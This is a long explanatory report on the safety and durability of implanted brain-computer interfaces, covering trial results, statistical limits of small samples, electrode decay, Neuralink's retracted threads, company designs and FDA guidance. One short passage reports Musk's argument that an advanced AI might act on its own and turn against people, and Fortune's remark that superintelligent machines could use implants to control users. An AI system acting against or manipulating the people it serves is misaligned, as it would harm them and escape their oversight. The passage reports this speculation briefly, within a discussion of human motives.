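The SWITCH trial in Melbourne tested the Stentrode, an endovascular stent carrying electrodes, made by Synchron. The trial enrolled five people and implanted the device in four of them, all men, with an average age of 61. *Assessment of Safety of a Fully Implanted Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface* (2023) reports no serious adverse events, blocked veins or device migration during 12 months of follow-up for each man.

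Xing and colleagues reported that scans at 3 and 12 months showed no clot in the vein, and that the far end of the device had shifted by less than half a millimetre on average. The participants had eight mild adverse effects: four cases of bruising at the incision, two of anaemia, one collection of blood at the neck and one case of fatigue. All eight resolved without treatment.

Because the participants took anti-clotting drugs throughout, the result applies to the stent and the drugs together. The trial excluded people with bleeding disorders, resistance to aspirin or clopidogrel, or a past deep vein thrombosis, according to its listing on Veeva, a clinical-trial directory. People with paralysis are prone to deep vein thrombosis, so excluding those who have had it could rule out a fair number of possible users. A scan showing an open vein also doesn't fully establish that the vessel is unharmed.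 In sheep with the same type of device, new tissue grew over the stent and the vessel wall changed shape unevenly while the electrical readings stayed stable.

COMMAND, Synchron's American trial, followed six more people for a year. Citeline's *Synchron Announces Positive Results From Stentrode BCI Study, Plans For Pivotal Study* (2024) says that none had a serious adverse event related to the implant. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports the narrower finding of no device-linked serious events "related to the brain or vasculature". In NeuroNews' *Synchron’s endovascular BCI achieves positive results in US COMMAND study*, the primary endpoint covers only events that caused death or permanent increased disability. A serious infection around the electronics under the skin, if the patient recovered, would contradict Citeline's description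 but not the other two.

### Electrodes on the surface, and electrodes that stimulate

Surface electrodes have no safety study comparable to BrainGate's. The long-term evidence consists of individual cases and small programmes, including one person who could still use a fully implanted system at home after five years. Two newer reports on 1,024-channel arrays describe electrodes that surgeons used briefly during an operation, so they provide no evidence about the effects of years of implantation. No disaster has been reported, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody can calculate a complication rate without a full count of recipients and their complications.

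Some intracortical implants also deliver current to the brain, which could in principle injure tissue or set off a seizure. *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans*, by Greenspon, Hobbs and colleagues, followed five people with spinal cord injuries for 2 to 10 years. Each had two electrode arrays in the brain area that registers touch from the hand. Over a combined 27 years, they received more than 168 million pulses with no serious adverse events.

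Researchers recorded 53 occasions when a sensation continued after the stimulation stopped. Most of these sensations lasted less than ten seconds, and the longest lasted about nine and a half minutes. None was painful or needed treatment. Every participant had at least three, and one had 25.

The weakness of this evidence is that participants received only 623 hours of stimulation in total, under four minutes a day per person, in closely monitored sessions with preset limits. Someone using a prosthetic hand that stimulated for two hours a day would exceed the whole group's total in less than a year. Ten years with the implant therefore involved much less stimulation than ten years of everyday use would.

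All three studies had nearly the same rate of device-related events, but the events differed in severity. BrainGate had 2.0 per person-year, SWITCH had eight in four person-years, also 2.0, and the stimulation study had 53 in 27, or just under 2.0. The BrainGate figure includes a life-threatening seizure, while the stimulation figure consists entirely of brief tingles and similar sensations. This difference illustrates why Xing's team warn against reducing such counts to one measure of incidence.

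### Comparison with older brain surgery

Two established treatments have much larger safety records. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons pass a wire several centimetres into the brain and connect it to a pulse generator under the skin, most often to treat Parkinson's disease or tremor. Responsive neurostimulation (RNS) detects the start of an epileptic seizure and delivers a pulse to interrupt it. Rubin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 1,714 DBS patients and a long-term RNS trial with 230. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives typical ranges for subdural electrodes, which surgeons lay under the dura to locate the source of seizures.

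| Procedure | Infection | Bleeding | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, 14 people | 1 skin infection, none deeper | 1 small bleed during surgery | Seizures in 3 people |
| DBS for tremor, 1,714 people | 3.4% | 2.4% | Seizures in 2.3% |
| RNS for epilepsy, 230 people | 12.1%, at the implant site | 2.7% | Some damaged leads needed repair |
| Subdural electrodes | 1–3% | 0–4%, with symptoms | Permanent deficit in under 1% |

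Rubin's team conclude that BrainGate's safety is comparable to that of DBS and RNS. The data are compatible with that conclusion, but a sample of 14 is too small to establish it. If the true risk of a deep infection with BrainGate were 3.4% per participant, there would still be a 62% chance (0.966^14) that none of the 14 would get one.

The seizure data, however, weakly suggest a higher risk with BrainGate than with DBS. If the risk were 2.3%, as in the DBS patients, there would be only about a 4% chance of two or more early seizure cases among 14 people. But both men who had seizures had old head injuries and gaps in preventive medication, and when several complications are compared, there is a fair chance that one will look unusual.

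Complication rates from deep brain stimulation (DBS) and subdural monitoring are still the best available guide to the risks of opening a skull and leaving hardware inside, but they apply only partly to brain-computer interfaces, overstating some risks and understating others. A DBS wire goes far deeper than a BrainGate electrode and so passes more blood vessels, but DBS hardware lies entirely under the skin, while BrainGate's connector leaves a permanent opening. Subdural monitoring usually lasts days or weeks, so its rates are almost no help in estimating risk five years after implantation. Patients with epilepsy already have seizures, which makes it hard to tell whether the implant causes more.

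Trial patients also differ from elective users. A person with tetraplegia may have weak lungs, poor circulation and a high risk of clots, all of which make surgery more dangerous. But they often have carers who check the wound every day, so they may get help with an infection sooner than someone who lives independently.

### What zero events can prove

None of the 14 BrainGate participants suffered permanent harm from the device. How large could the risk still be? Suppose each person independently faces the same risk p. The chance that all n people escape is

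(1 − p)ⁿ

When p is high, a clean record becomes unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 14, this gives 19%. If the true risk were 19%, there would be a one in twenty chance that nobody in a group of 14 was harmed, so the trial rules out higher risks with reasonable confidence, but few lower ones. For larger groups, the bound is about 3/n.

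| People followed, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 4 (SWITCH) | 53% |
| 10 (SWITCH and COMMAND together) | 26% |
| 14 (BrainGate) | 19% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The true risk may be far below these bounds, as experience with DBS suggests. But that inference depends on the resemblance between the two operations, with all the problems just described. To show from implant data alone that the risk of permanent harm is below 1%, a company would need about 300 recipients with no cases, or about 470 with one case. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 recipients with no cases.

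The 19% bound is slightly too low for BrainGate, because its main safety endpoint covered the first year and two participants died of ALS before the year was over. Rubin and colleagues report that 12 people reached the endpoint, which raises the bound to 22%. Later harm is even harder to rule out. Only two participants used the system for more than five years, and a clean record in two people, taken alone, is compatible with a five-year risk of up to 78%. To show that the five-year risk is no higher than 1%, a company therefore has to follow about 300 people for five years each.

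The study was also too small to detect a small increase in rare infections. Rubin's team note that about 1.4 people in 100,000 in the general population get bacterial meningitis each year. The study recorded no cases in 33.4 person-years, which puts the upper bound on participants' risk at about 9% a year, some 6,500 times the background rate. The team calculate that the study had less than a 1% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

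In a statement carried by Radio USA, Neuralink claimed "zero serious device-related adverse events", whereas BrainGate had six. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* repeated the claim in January 2026. With no events in 21 people, the upper bound on the risk is 13%. By November the company was citing more than 30 participants, according to Silverman, and if there had still been no such events, the bound would have been just under 10%. These figures assume that every participant has been followed for long enough and that Neuralink classifies events as strictly as BrainGate did. *Overcoming failure*, a review of implanted neural interfaces, finds that hospitals and researchers are inconsistent about which events they classify as serious. Outsiders would need a full list of events to check Neuralink's classification. The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human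 Clinical Data for Peer Review* reports that the company sent a journal the safety results of its first three patients, but even if none of them had a serious device-related event, the risk could still be as high as 63%.

### Harm that the records can miss

Pooling the trials to get a larger sample is difficult. According to the October 2026 review by Xing and colleagues, the same person often appears in several papers, so adding up participants across papers counts some people twice. Reviews also differ in whom they include, so the earlier count was 67 implanted participants while another review included 214 patients. Even if all 67 had avoided permanent harm, the upper bound on the rate of such harm would be 4.4%.

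Hardware changes cause a similar problem. Years of experience with an older model may not apply to a person who receives a new one. Xing's team want researchers to record exposure separately for each version of the hardware and software. Applied strictly, this would shrink the relevant sample for any company that improves its device often.

The FDA's public database of device problems, MAUDE, is useful for spotting new types of failure, but it can't be used to calculate how often failures occur because it lacks a reliable count of how many people have each device and for how long.

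Some harm to participants so far may also have gone unnoticed. BrainGate surgeons place electrodes in the part of the brain that moves the hand, in participants who have little or no hand movement. Rubin's team acknowledge that a slight further loss of strength could escape detection. The finding of no permanent disability is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a healthy person, who could lose the use of a working hand. Brain scans do not show microscopic damage, and researchers can usually examine the tissue and electrodes only after the device is removed or the participant dies.

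Follow-up tends to decline after a participant stops using the device. Xing and colleagues propose recording a final status for every implant, such as removed, left in place but inactive, or lost to follow-up, along with a shared set of basic safety data. Nobody has yet tested whether their scheme works across hospitals.

They also argue that losing a function can itself be a harm. A woman with ALS in Utrecht, the Netherlands, used a surface implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control then became unreliable, and she stopped using the implant seven and a half years after surgery. Her doctors found no technical fault, so a conventional count of device failures would not include her case.

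## How long implanted electrodes keep working

The longest published records of an implanted BCI working in a person cover about ten years. Someone who chose one at 30 and wanted to use it until 80 would need fifty years of use. How many brain operations that would take depends on why implants fail and how much of the lost performance better software can restore.

### How implants fail

Inserting an electrode damages small blood vessels and kills some of the cells nearby. Over the following weeks, support cells called glia form a scar around the electrode, and some neurons may die or end up farther from the tip. Even a thin scar matters, because an electrode can pick up a single neuron's spikes only at very close range. *Longitudinal multimodal assessment of neurodegeneration and vascular remodeling correlated with signal degradation* (Solarana, Ye and colleagues, 2020) tracks this damage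 in living mice. It describes high rates of signal loss from penetrating electrodes within the first year.

Electrodes can also move relative to the brain, which shifts slightly inside the skull with every heartbeat and breath while wires hold the electrodes back. *Finite element model predicts micromotion-induced strain profiles* links the resulting strain on the tissue to how well electrode arrays perform in humans and monkeys. Tissue from the brain's membranes can grow down around an array and push it out of place, which contributed to nearly 30% of long-term failures in some monkey studies.

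The materials also decay. Each needle of a Utah array is a silicon shaft with a metal tip, and a plastic coating insulates everything except the tip. If the plastic cracks, the electrode picks up signals from a wider area and mixes together signals from more neurons. If fluid gets under the metal, it can dissolve the silicon.

*Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* (Hahn, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes several cases in which the fault was in the wiring. One early participant regained many signals after a repair to the pedestal on day 190, then lost them again months later for unknown reasons. Another knocked her pedestal against a headboard on day 181, and her signals only partly recovered. In a third participant, the surgeon had probably left the wires under tension, so many of the electrode tips may have rested on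 the cortex instead of inside it.

A fully implanted device has no external connector that can be knocked, but it needs a battery. Daily recharging adds up to about 3,650 cycles in ten years, and rechargeable cells lose capacity with use. If the battery sits in the skull with the electronics, replacing it may require another operation on the head. The human evidence on batteries is reassuring but limited. Xing and colleagues cite one surface implant whose battery still supplied a usable voltage after five years.

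### Examining 980 electrodes after removal

The most detailed evidence on material decay comes from Bjånes, Kellis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying physical degradation alongside recording and stimulation performance of 980 intracortical microelectrodes*. They examined 11 Utah arrays with a scanning electron microscope. Surgeons had removed ten of them from three people with spinal cord injuries after 956, 1,988 and 2,130 days, or 2.6 to 5.8 years. The eleventh, a control, had never left its sterile packaging, so 880 of the 980 electrodes had been in a brain.

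Six experts scored the electrodes from 1 (intact) to 4 (severely damaged) on five kinds of damage: lost tip metal, metal coming away from the silicon, faulty insulation, a broken or eroded shaft, and attached tissue. The control array was almost intact. On platinum-tipped electrodes, four of the five kinds of damage increased with time in the brain. Shaft damage was worse at about 1,000 days than at 2,000, partly because of one badly damaged array. Woeppel, Hughes and colleagues had already found more damage after longer implantation in six arrays removed after 182 and 980 days (*Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex for Brain-Computer-Interfaces*, 2021).

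The images suggest that small holes open in the tip metal, fluid reaches the silicon and etches it, and the undermined metal then flakes off. Wherever Bjånes and colleagues saw holes, they also saw etched silicon underneath, but they say confirming the mechanism would take laboratory corrosion tests.

Visible damage was a poor predictor of how well an electrode worked. The team classed 280 of the implanted electrodes as highly damaged, but 122 of these (44%) had still recorded good neural signals shortly before removal. In one group of platinum electrodes, the more damaged ones tended to have clearer signals, apparently because one array happened to have both heavy damage and good recordings. An electrode may need only a small patch of surviving metal to work. The microscope images also left out part of the back of each tip, so some electrodes may have been less damaged than they looked.

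The tip material also seemed to matter. In the participant who had both types of electrode, 67 of the 96 tipped with iridium oxide recorded good signals at the end, compared with 97 of the 288 tipped with platinum, even though the iridium oxide was in worse condition. But the two types were in different brain areas, which could explain some or all of the difference.

The study says little about scarring, because the surgeons left the surrounding tissue in place to protect the participants.

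### Losing signals without losing control

Users may keep control after some electrodes fail, because researchers can refit the decoder to the electrodes that remain. Suppose a decoder computes a cursor's rightward speed as 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the increases in spike count at two electrodes. If an attempted movement raises each count by 10, the output is 10. If the second electrode then fails, the output falls to 5 and the cursor moves at half speed. Recalibration can raise the first weight to 1, restoring the output to 10.

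Recalibration can't restore the noise reduction from averaging two electrodes. If each count has independent random noise of size σ, the two-electrode decoder has noise of σ/√2, about 0.71σ, while the one-electrode decoder has noise of σ. After recalibration, the cursor moves at its original speed but is about 40% shakier than it was with two electrodes.

Hahn and colleagues measured signal and control in the 14 people from the BrainGate safety study, now followed for up to 7.6 years and an average of 2.8. They counted an electrode as working if it detected at least two spikes a second. Only 41% of electrodes worked in the first three months, and 34% did in the last three, a drop of about one-sixth. Results varied widely between arrays. Three of the 20 declined sharply within a year, while a few improved.

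To measure control, the team ran the same type of decoder on old recordings of cursor tasks. They scored each decoded movement by dividing the size of the part that pointed at the target by the size of the error. Able-bodied people with a mouse scored 6.29. A typical array reached about a third of that, and the three best peaked above 4.5. Eleven of the 14 arrays with suitable data stayed above 1, the team's cut-off for meaningful control, throughout the participant's time in the trial. The average score rose slightly over time, by 0.34.

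This is probably somewhat optimistic, because the control analysis leaves out the first five participants, whose recordings were unsuitable, and two of them had arrays that declined sharply in the first year. Still, it is much better than animal studies led researchers to expect. More than half of the human arrays kept at least 20% of their electrodes working over three years, compared with fewer than 15% of arrays in an earlier monkey study.

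Two other findings help explain why control lasts. When the team randomly left electrodes out of the analysis, the score fell with the logarithm of the number remaining. Each halving therefore lowers the score by about the same amount, whether from 192 electrodes to 96 or from 24 to 12, so a large array can lose many electrodes before control becomes poor. Decoders can also use the total power in the frequency band where spikes occur, which includes spikes too faint to count individually. One participant had good control with this method despite having few working electrodes as measured by spike counts.

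Control can also fail while the electrodes are working. In the Johns Hopkins trial of surface electrodes, Candrea and colleagues found that a temporary weakening of one man's signal could stop their fixed click decoder from working. A new decoder, trained on less than 15 minutes of data, restored performance. Luo and colleagues reported good signals from all but four of his 128 electrodes.

The Utrecht participant permanently lost control of her implant. Her use of it declined after about the sixth year, possibly because of her illness. Some researchers suspect that very late-stage ALS weakens the signals from the motor cortex itself. Hahn and colleagues saw no apparent decline in three BrainGate participants with ALS whose control they could track, but none of them had reached a completely locked-in state. If ALS was the cause in Utrecht, a healthy user would not face the same problem.

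### The longest human records

| Implant | Time in the brain | Condition at the last report |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's glass cone electrode, one man | About 10 years | Researchers could still record from it |
| Utah arrays for touch, one participant | 10 years | 60% of electrodes still produced sensations |
| BrainGate Utah arrays, longest of 14 people | 7.6 years | Most arrays in the group still gave usable control |
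| Utrecht surface implant, one woman | 7.5 years | Control unreliable, no technical fault found |
| Utah arrays in the removal study, two people | 5.4 and 5.8 years | Best array still recorded spikes on 64 of 96 electrodes |
| Surface implant for spinal cord injury, one person | 5 years | Still usable at home |

The longest continuous implants now known have lasted about ten years, and there are only two of them. The SWITCH and COMMAND trials of endovascular electrodes reported results after 12 months.

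Many of these periods ended, or the reports stopped, while the device still worked. Participants died of their disease, left the trial or had their implants removed at the end of the study. The durations are therefore mostly lower limits on how long the hardware could last. But researchers are more likely to write a long follow-up about a device that kept working.

The ten-year Utah arrays belong to a participant in the stimulation study by Greenspon and colleagues. Across all five participants, 64% of electrodes still reliably produced a sensation, about a fifth fewer than at the start. The University of Pittsburgh's medical centre, UPMC (2026), reports that the decline sped up later in the study. These figures measure whether participants could feel a pulse, so they do not show how well a ten-year-old array would record movement.

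The detection threshold, the smallest current that participants could feel, rose by an average of 3.67 microamperes a year, according to Xing and colleagues; the study's abstract gives about 3.5. Researchers can turn up the current to compensate, but only within safety limits. In the removal study, stimulation typically ranged from 5 to 100 microamperes. If an electrode's threshold started at 30 microamperes and rose steadily by 3.67 a year, it would reach 67 after ten years and 100 after 19. It would reach 100 sooner if the decay accelerated.

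### Neuralink's retracted threads

Neuralink's flexible threads failed in a different way. Its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received an implant with 64 threads of 16 electrodes each. Neuralink (2024) disclosed that "a number of threads" had pulled out of the brain in the weeks after surgery. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reported that 85% of the threads had detached and around 870 of the 1,024 electrodes no longer worked.

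Arbaugh's best daily cursor score rose from about 4 bits per second to 8 in the first days, dropped to about 2, then gradually climbed back to around 8. Neuralink's engineers had made the recording algorithm more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons, improved the decoder and changed the user interface. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from an easier interface rather than better use of the brain signals.

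A full recovery with 15% of the electrodes fits the BrainGate finding fairly well, because going from 1,024 electrodes to about 154 is fewer than three halvings. The comparison is loose, because Hahn and colleagues removed electrodes at random from a different kind of array, while Arbaugh lost whole threads.

Arbaugh asked whether surgeons could remove, fix or replace the implant. According to Popular Science, Neuralink's medical team preferred to gather more information rather than operate on his brain again. The software changes restored his control without surgery, but they could not return the threads to their original positions.

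Neuralink changed the surgery for the second participant. Its *PRIME Study Progress Update* describes measures to reduce brain movement during the operation and to narrow the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. The update reported no thread retraction in this man, but it was published only the month after his surgery. The 39% in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* amounts to about 400 electrodes. The two reports are compatible because a thread can stay in place while many of its electrodes record nothing useful. In BrainGate, too, only 41% of electrodes detected spikes in the early months.

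One person going a month without thread retraction is weak evidence that the problem is solved. Neuralink now has more than 30 participants, and a proper test would count the working threads in each of them over several years.

### Fifty years of replacements

Take a healthy 30-year-old who wants a working implant until the age of 80. If each device lasts L years, the person needs 50/L devices, rounded up, and one fewer replacement operation than that. If each operation carries an independent risk r of a certain harm, the chance of suffering it at least once over n operations, including the first, is

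1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The table uses three values of r. The 1% value is a round figure for permanent harm, near the top of the range for subdural electrodes. The 3% value is close to the infection rate in deep brain stimulation. The 0.1% value assumes surgery far safer than the BCI trials have been large enough to demonstrate.

| Device lifetime | Operations in total | Of which replacements | Cumulative risk at 0.1% each | At 1% each | At 3% each |
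|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 | 9 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 26% |
| 10 years | 5 | 4 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 14% |
| 20 years | 3 | 2 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 8.7% |

If each operation carried a 1% risk of permanent harm, a person whose devices each lasted five years would have almost a one in ten chance of such harm from all their operations combined. Making the devices last ten years would roughly halve that chance, as would halving the risk of each operation.

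This calculation assumes that the surgeon removes the old device and implants the new one in a single operation. If each replacement took two operations, the five-year case would involve 19 operations, and a 1% risk in each would give a cumulative risk of 17%. The risk may also rise with each replacement, because the patient is older and the old hardware may not come out cleanly, as happened in two of the BrainGate removals. A design that let surgeons replace the battery and electronics but keep the electrodes would reduce the risk.

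A five-year lifetime is realistic for many Utah arrays. The evidence for ten years comes from two people, and the 20-year row is an extrapolation because nobody has had an implanted BCI that long. The share of working BrainGate electrodes fell by 2.5 percentage points a year. If it kept falling at that rate, it would go from 41% to 16% after ten years and reach zero after about 16. If it fell by the same proportion each year instead, 21% would still work after ten years and 11% after 20, which might be enough with a large array and a good decoder. The existing data aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

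A healthy user might also replace a working device to get newer hardware. Someone who upgraded every five years would face the risks in the top row, however durable the electrodes were.

### When the company or the trial ends

A working implant can become useless if its outside support ends. Even a wireless one needs a charger, compatible software and someone who can repair it.

BrainGate's early participants were lucky that universities took over when Cyberkinetics withdrew. The woman who drank coffee using a robotic arm had received her implant while the company still ran the trial.

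Others have lost their devices. In Australia, a woman known as Patient R had a brain implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of funds, and surgeons removed the implant although she wanted to keep it. Second Sight, which made a retinal implant for blind people, stopped supporting it around 2020, and users could no longer rely on repairs.

When support ends, the choice is usually between removing the implant, which requires more surgery, and leaving an inactive device in the head. Xing and colleagues conclude that existing work on consent and abandonment supports discussing the end of support before implantation, including who will provide technical help, what the participant can use instead, whether the implant can be removed and who pays. They note that this existing work does not establish a universal legal rule.

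An implant user could depend on one supplier for 50 years. If a company had a 2% chance each year of closing or dropping its product, the chance of it still supporting the implant after 50 years would be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Another organization might take over, as the universities did with BrainGate, but if none did, the user might need a different device and another operation even if the old electrodes still worked.

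## Companies and regulators prepare for human trials, 2016 to 2023

After Cyberkinetics sold the BrainGate patents in 2009, university teams continued the research, but they had no product to sell. By 2021 several start-ups were competing to make one. Kahn and Vanian (2022) reported in *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup* that investors put $531 million into brain-computing companies that year, nearly four times the 2020 total. Many in the field credited the increase to Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016. Matt Angle, who runs the rival company Paradromics, said he could not have funded it the same way if Musk had not "normalized this field".

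Synchron, Neuralink, Precision Neuroscience and Paradromics made different choices about how much surgical risk to accept for a better signal.

### Four designs

Synchron accepted a weak signal so that surgeons would not have to open the skull. Its Stentrode carries 16 platinum electrodes on a stent, a tube of springy metal mesh. A doctor guides it by catheter from a neck vein into the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein that passes beside the motor cortex. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* describes a lead that runs from the stent to a unit below the collarbone, which sends the data through the skin by infrared light. The system samples each electrode 2,000 times a second, which is fast enough to record the summed activity of many neurons but too slow to trace a spike that lasts a millisecond.

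In a 190-day sheep study in *Over the Horizon*, the Stentrode recorded through a vein wall about as well as electrodes on top of the dura and slightly worse than electrodes beneath it. But doctors can place it only where there is a suitable vein, and 16 contacts in one vein cover little of the brain. In the SWITCH trial, researchers could decode five to seven attempted limb movements per person, according to *Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing*, and participants also used an eye tracker to control a computer.

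Neuralink made nearly the opposite choice. Musk (2019) argued in the white paper *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* that stiff needles provoke an immune response in soft brain tissue, and that a rigid grid cannot be steered around blood vessels. So Neuralink put its electrodes on polymer threads about 5 micrometres thick. These are too floppy to push into the brain on their own, so a robot hooks a fine needle through a loop at the end of each thread, pushes the thread in and withdraws the needle.

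The white paper describes a prototype for rats, with up to 3,072 electrodes and a USB-C cable. Over 19 operations, 87% of thread insertions succeeded. The robot could insert six threads a minute, but insertion took about 45 minutes per operation because the team kept adjusting the threads' positions to avoid blood vessels. On average, about 46% of the electrodes in the 1,536-channel version picked up spikes.

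The human version, the Link, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads and no cable. Going wireless creates a data problem. If the Link samples at the same rate and precision as the 2019 chip, its electrodes produce

1,024 × 19,300 samples × 10 bits ≈ 198 million bits per second

Conventional Bluetooth carries about 3 million bits per second, too little for the raw recording, so the implant has to process the signals itself and transmit a summary. Sending one eight-bit spike count per electrode 50 times a second would take about 0.4 million bits per second. But engineers then lose most of the raw recording and cannot search it later for signals the chip missed. The processing also uses power, which requires a battery and produces some heat inside the skull.

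Benjamin Rapoport, who first led Neuralink's surgical team, left and co-founded Precision Neuroscience to develop what it calls "minimally invasive" implants. Precision's array is a thin, flexible film with 1,024 electrodes that a surgeon can slide through a narrow slit in the skull onto the surface of the brain. The film doesn't penetrate the cortex, so it should be easier to remove, but its electrodes seldom pick up single neurons.

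Paradromics kept penetrating electrodes and made them from metal. Its Connexus implant has about 420 platinum-iridium wires, each thinner than a hair. The metal should resist corrosion better than a thin polymer film, but it is much stiffer than brain tissue. A lead under the skin connects the implant to a wireless unit in the chest, which keeps most of the power electronics away from the head.

| Company | Electrodes | Surgery | Data link | Main advantage | Main drawback |
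|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchron | 16, in a vein | Catheter through a neck vein | Infrared, from the chest | Skull stays closed | Blurred signal; risk of clots |
| Neuralink | 1,024 on threads, in the cortex | Robot, through a hole in the skull | Bluetooth, from the skull | Spikes from many neurons | Penetrates tissue; threads can move |
| Precision | 1,024 on a film, on the cortex | Slit in the skull | Cable, in the temporary version | Dense coverage without penetration | Few single-neuron signals |
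| Paradromics | About 420 wires, in the cortex | Opening in the skull | Wireless, from the chest | Spikes, with durable metal electrodes | Stiff wires in soft tissue |

The number of electrodes is a poor guide to which design is best. Kip Ludwig, a former programme director at the US National Institutes of Health, said in Reuters' *U.S. regulators rejected Elon Musk’s bid to test brain chips in humans* (2023) that experts still disagree about whether more electrodes help patients much. The BrainGate data suggest that adding electrodes brings diminishing returns, since each doubling of the count improved cursor control by about the same amount.

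### Restoring function or joining with AI

Synchron said it aimed to let paralysed people control digital devices. Paradromics wanted to restore communication to people who had lost it, and Precision also started with neurological patients. Neuralink's white paper also described medical goals, including restoring movement and sensation and treating neurological disorders.

Musk's own aim went much further. In Wait But Why's April 2017 article *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, he argued that AI would greatly surpass human abilities and that people communicate with computers too slowly to keep up. He thought an AI that gained little from its users would "just go by itself", and that the more separate it was from people, the more likely it was to turn on them. In his view, a fast enough brain link would make the AI feel like part of the user's own mind, and if billions of people had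 one, no single person or machine could easily dominate. He thought the interface had to arrive before AI got too far ahead.

Fortune (2022) pointed out that superintelligent machines could use the implants' two-way link to control people. Tim Urban objected that even with an implant, a person would still think far more slowly than a computer. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

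The bandwidth argument's own figures also imply a much smaller gain than the "many orders of magnitude" Musk hoped for. At 150 words a minute, five characters a word and roughly one bit per character, speech carries about 12 bits a second. A chart in Urban's article puts human thinking at 30 bits a second. If both figures are about right, a perfect link would let a person send information two or three times as fast as speech. Musk's best reply is that language discards much of a thought, so the 30 bits may leave out what an implant could add. Nobody has shown that an implant can transmit that extra content.

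The hardware was also far from ready. Neuralink's team suggested that an interface able to change the world would need to record a million neurons at once, but the most anyone had managed by 2017 was about 500. Reaching a million would take 11 doublings. At the historical rate of one doubling every 7.4 years, researchers would get there near the end of the century. If the number doubled every 18 months, as transistor counts once did, they would get there around 2034.

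One former employee told Reuters that Neuralink executives discussed property for outpatient centres across the country before they had a finished device. Vance (2022), in *Musk’s Neuralink plans to embed coin-sized computer brain implants into human patients*, reported that by late 2022 Musk had told a product meeting he feared advances in AI would make Neuralink's work worthless.

### The FDA's 2021 guidance

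The FDA held a public workshop on BCIs in 2014, published draft advice in February 2019 and issued the final version on 20 May 2021. The agency called it "leapfrog" guidance, meaning early advice on a technology that is still developing. The advice is not binding, so companies may propose other methods.

The FDA limited the guidance to implants that restore lost movement or sensation in patients with paralysis or amputation. These include devices attached to nerves outside the brain. The guidance does not mention healthy users, but they fall outside its scope because they have no lost function to restore. A company developing an implant for other users should ask the agency for separate advice.

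Most of the guidance concerns tests before the first human operation. The FDA recommends that companies

- age the electrodes artificially and check them for damage
- bend and pull the leads, and measure leaking current after soaking them
- check that the casing is sealed, and measure how hot the battery gets in a short circuit
- test the wireless link, and the risks of putting the implant in an MRI scanner
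- test all the parts together as one system.

The FDA says animal studies should normally use the finished device. A pathologist who does not know which group each animal was in should examine the tissue for dead neurons and other injuries. If surgeons will later remove the implant from people, the animal study should include removal too. The FDA warns that results in animals may not accurately predict how long electrodes will work in humans.

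For clinical trials, the FDA recommends at least a year of follow-up and testing at home, where carers have to start the system and watch for problems. It also recommends that investigators record every adverse event. In a pivotal trial, the main measure of benefit should be validated for the patients being treated, and the company should say how large an improvement would matter to them, so a faster cursor in the laboratory might not be enough to show benefit.

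The FDA advises companies to consider requiring that participants can speak or type, and excluding people who depend on a ventilator or have had seizures. Applied strictly, these criteria would exclude many people with late-stage ALS who could benefit greatly. A company can propose different criteria if it gives a clinical reason.

The agency also expects acceptable risk to depend on need. It says, for example, that a person with quadriplegia may accept more risk from a brain implant than someone who has lost one limb. By the same reasoning, the acceptable risk for a healthy volunteer would be even lower.

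The guidance gives no target for the size of a pivotal trial. In an FDA (2021) webinar on 29 July, Synchron's chief executive, Thomas Oxley, asked how many participants the agency expected and what control group would be suitable. Heather Dean, who led the FDA team responsible for many BCIs, said that devices and patients varied too much for a general answer and advised companies to discuss their plans early. Companies therefore could not tell from the guidance how long or expensive their pivotal trials would be.

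### Permission for Synchron and a refusal for Neuralink

Synchron had just received its investigational device exemption (IDE). McBride (2021), in *Competitor to Elon Musk's Neuralink beats it to FDA trial*, reported on 28 July that the company planned an early feasibility study with six patients. It had already implanted its device in four people in Australia. J Mocco, Synchron's chief medical officer, estimated that a device could reach the market in three to five years, or by mid-2026. Cyberkinetics had given the same range in 2004, and neither company met its estimate.

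Neuralink applied in early 2022, and the FDA refused. The refusal became public only in March 2023, when Reuters reported it on the basis of interviews with seven current and former employees. The written decision is confidential, and the FDA declined to comment. According to the employees, the agency listed dozens of problems, including these major concerns:

- The lithium battery could fail, and stray current could damage brain tissue.
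- The threads could migrate to other parts of the brain, where they might cause inflammation or rupture blood vessels.
- Surgeons might not be able to remove the device without harming the brain.
- The device could overheat.

These concerns were reasonable. BrainGate surgeons had trouble with two of their five removals, and threads did move in Neuralink's first participant, although out of the brain rather than through it. A Neuralink engineer said publicly in November 2022 that the threads came out "quite easily" because they caused so little scarring. Several employees called this misleading and unsupported by animal studies, according to two Neuralink sources and internal discussions that Reuters saw.

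A first refusal is fairly common. The FDA told Reuters that it approved about two-thirds of device-trial applications on the first attempt and 85% by the end of a second review. The agency also suggested that Neuralink could begin with a few participants and add more months later, according to two people familiar with the talks, but the company was disappointed because this could delay final approval.

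Neuralink announced in May 2023 that it had permission for its first human trial. The FDA confirmed that it had cleared the implant and the surgical robot for the trial but gave no details, according to The Express Tribune, so it is unclear which problems Neuralink had solved and which the FDA had decided to handle through limits on the trial. Synchron had received its permission almost two years earlier.

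### The dispute over animal studies

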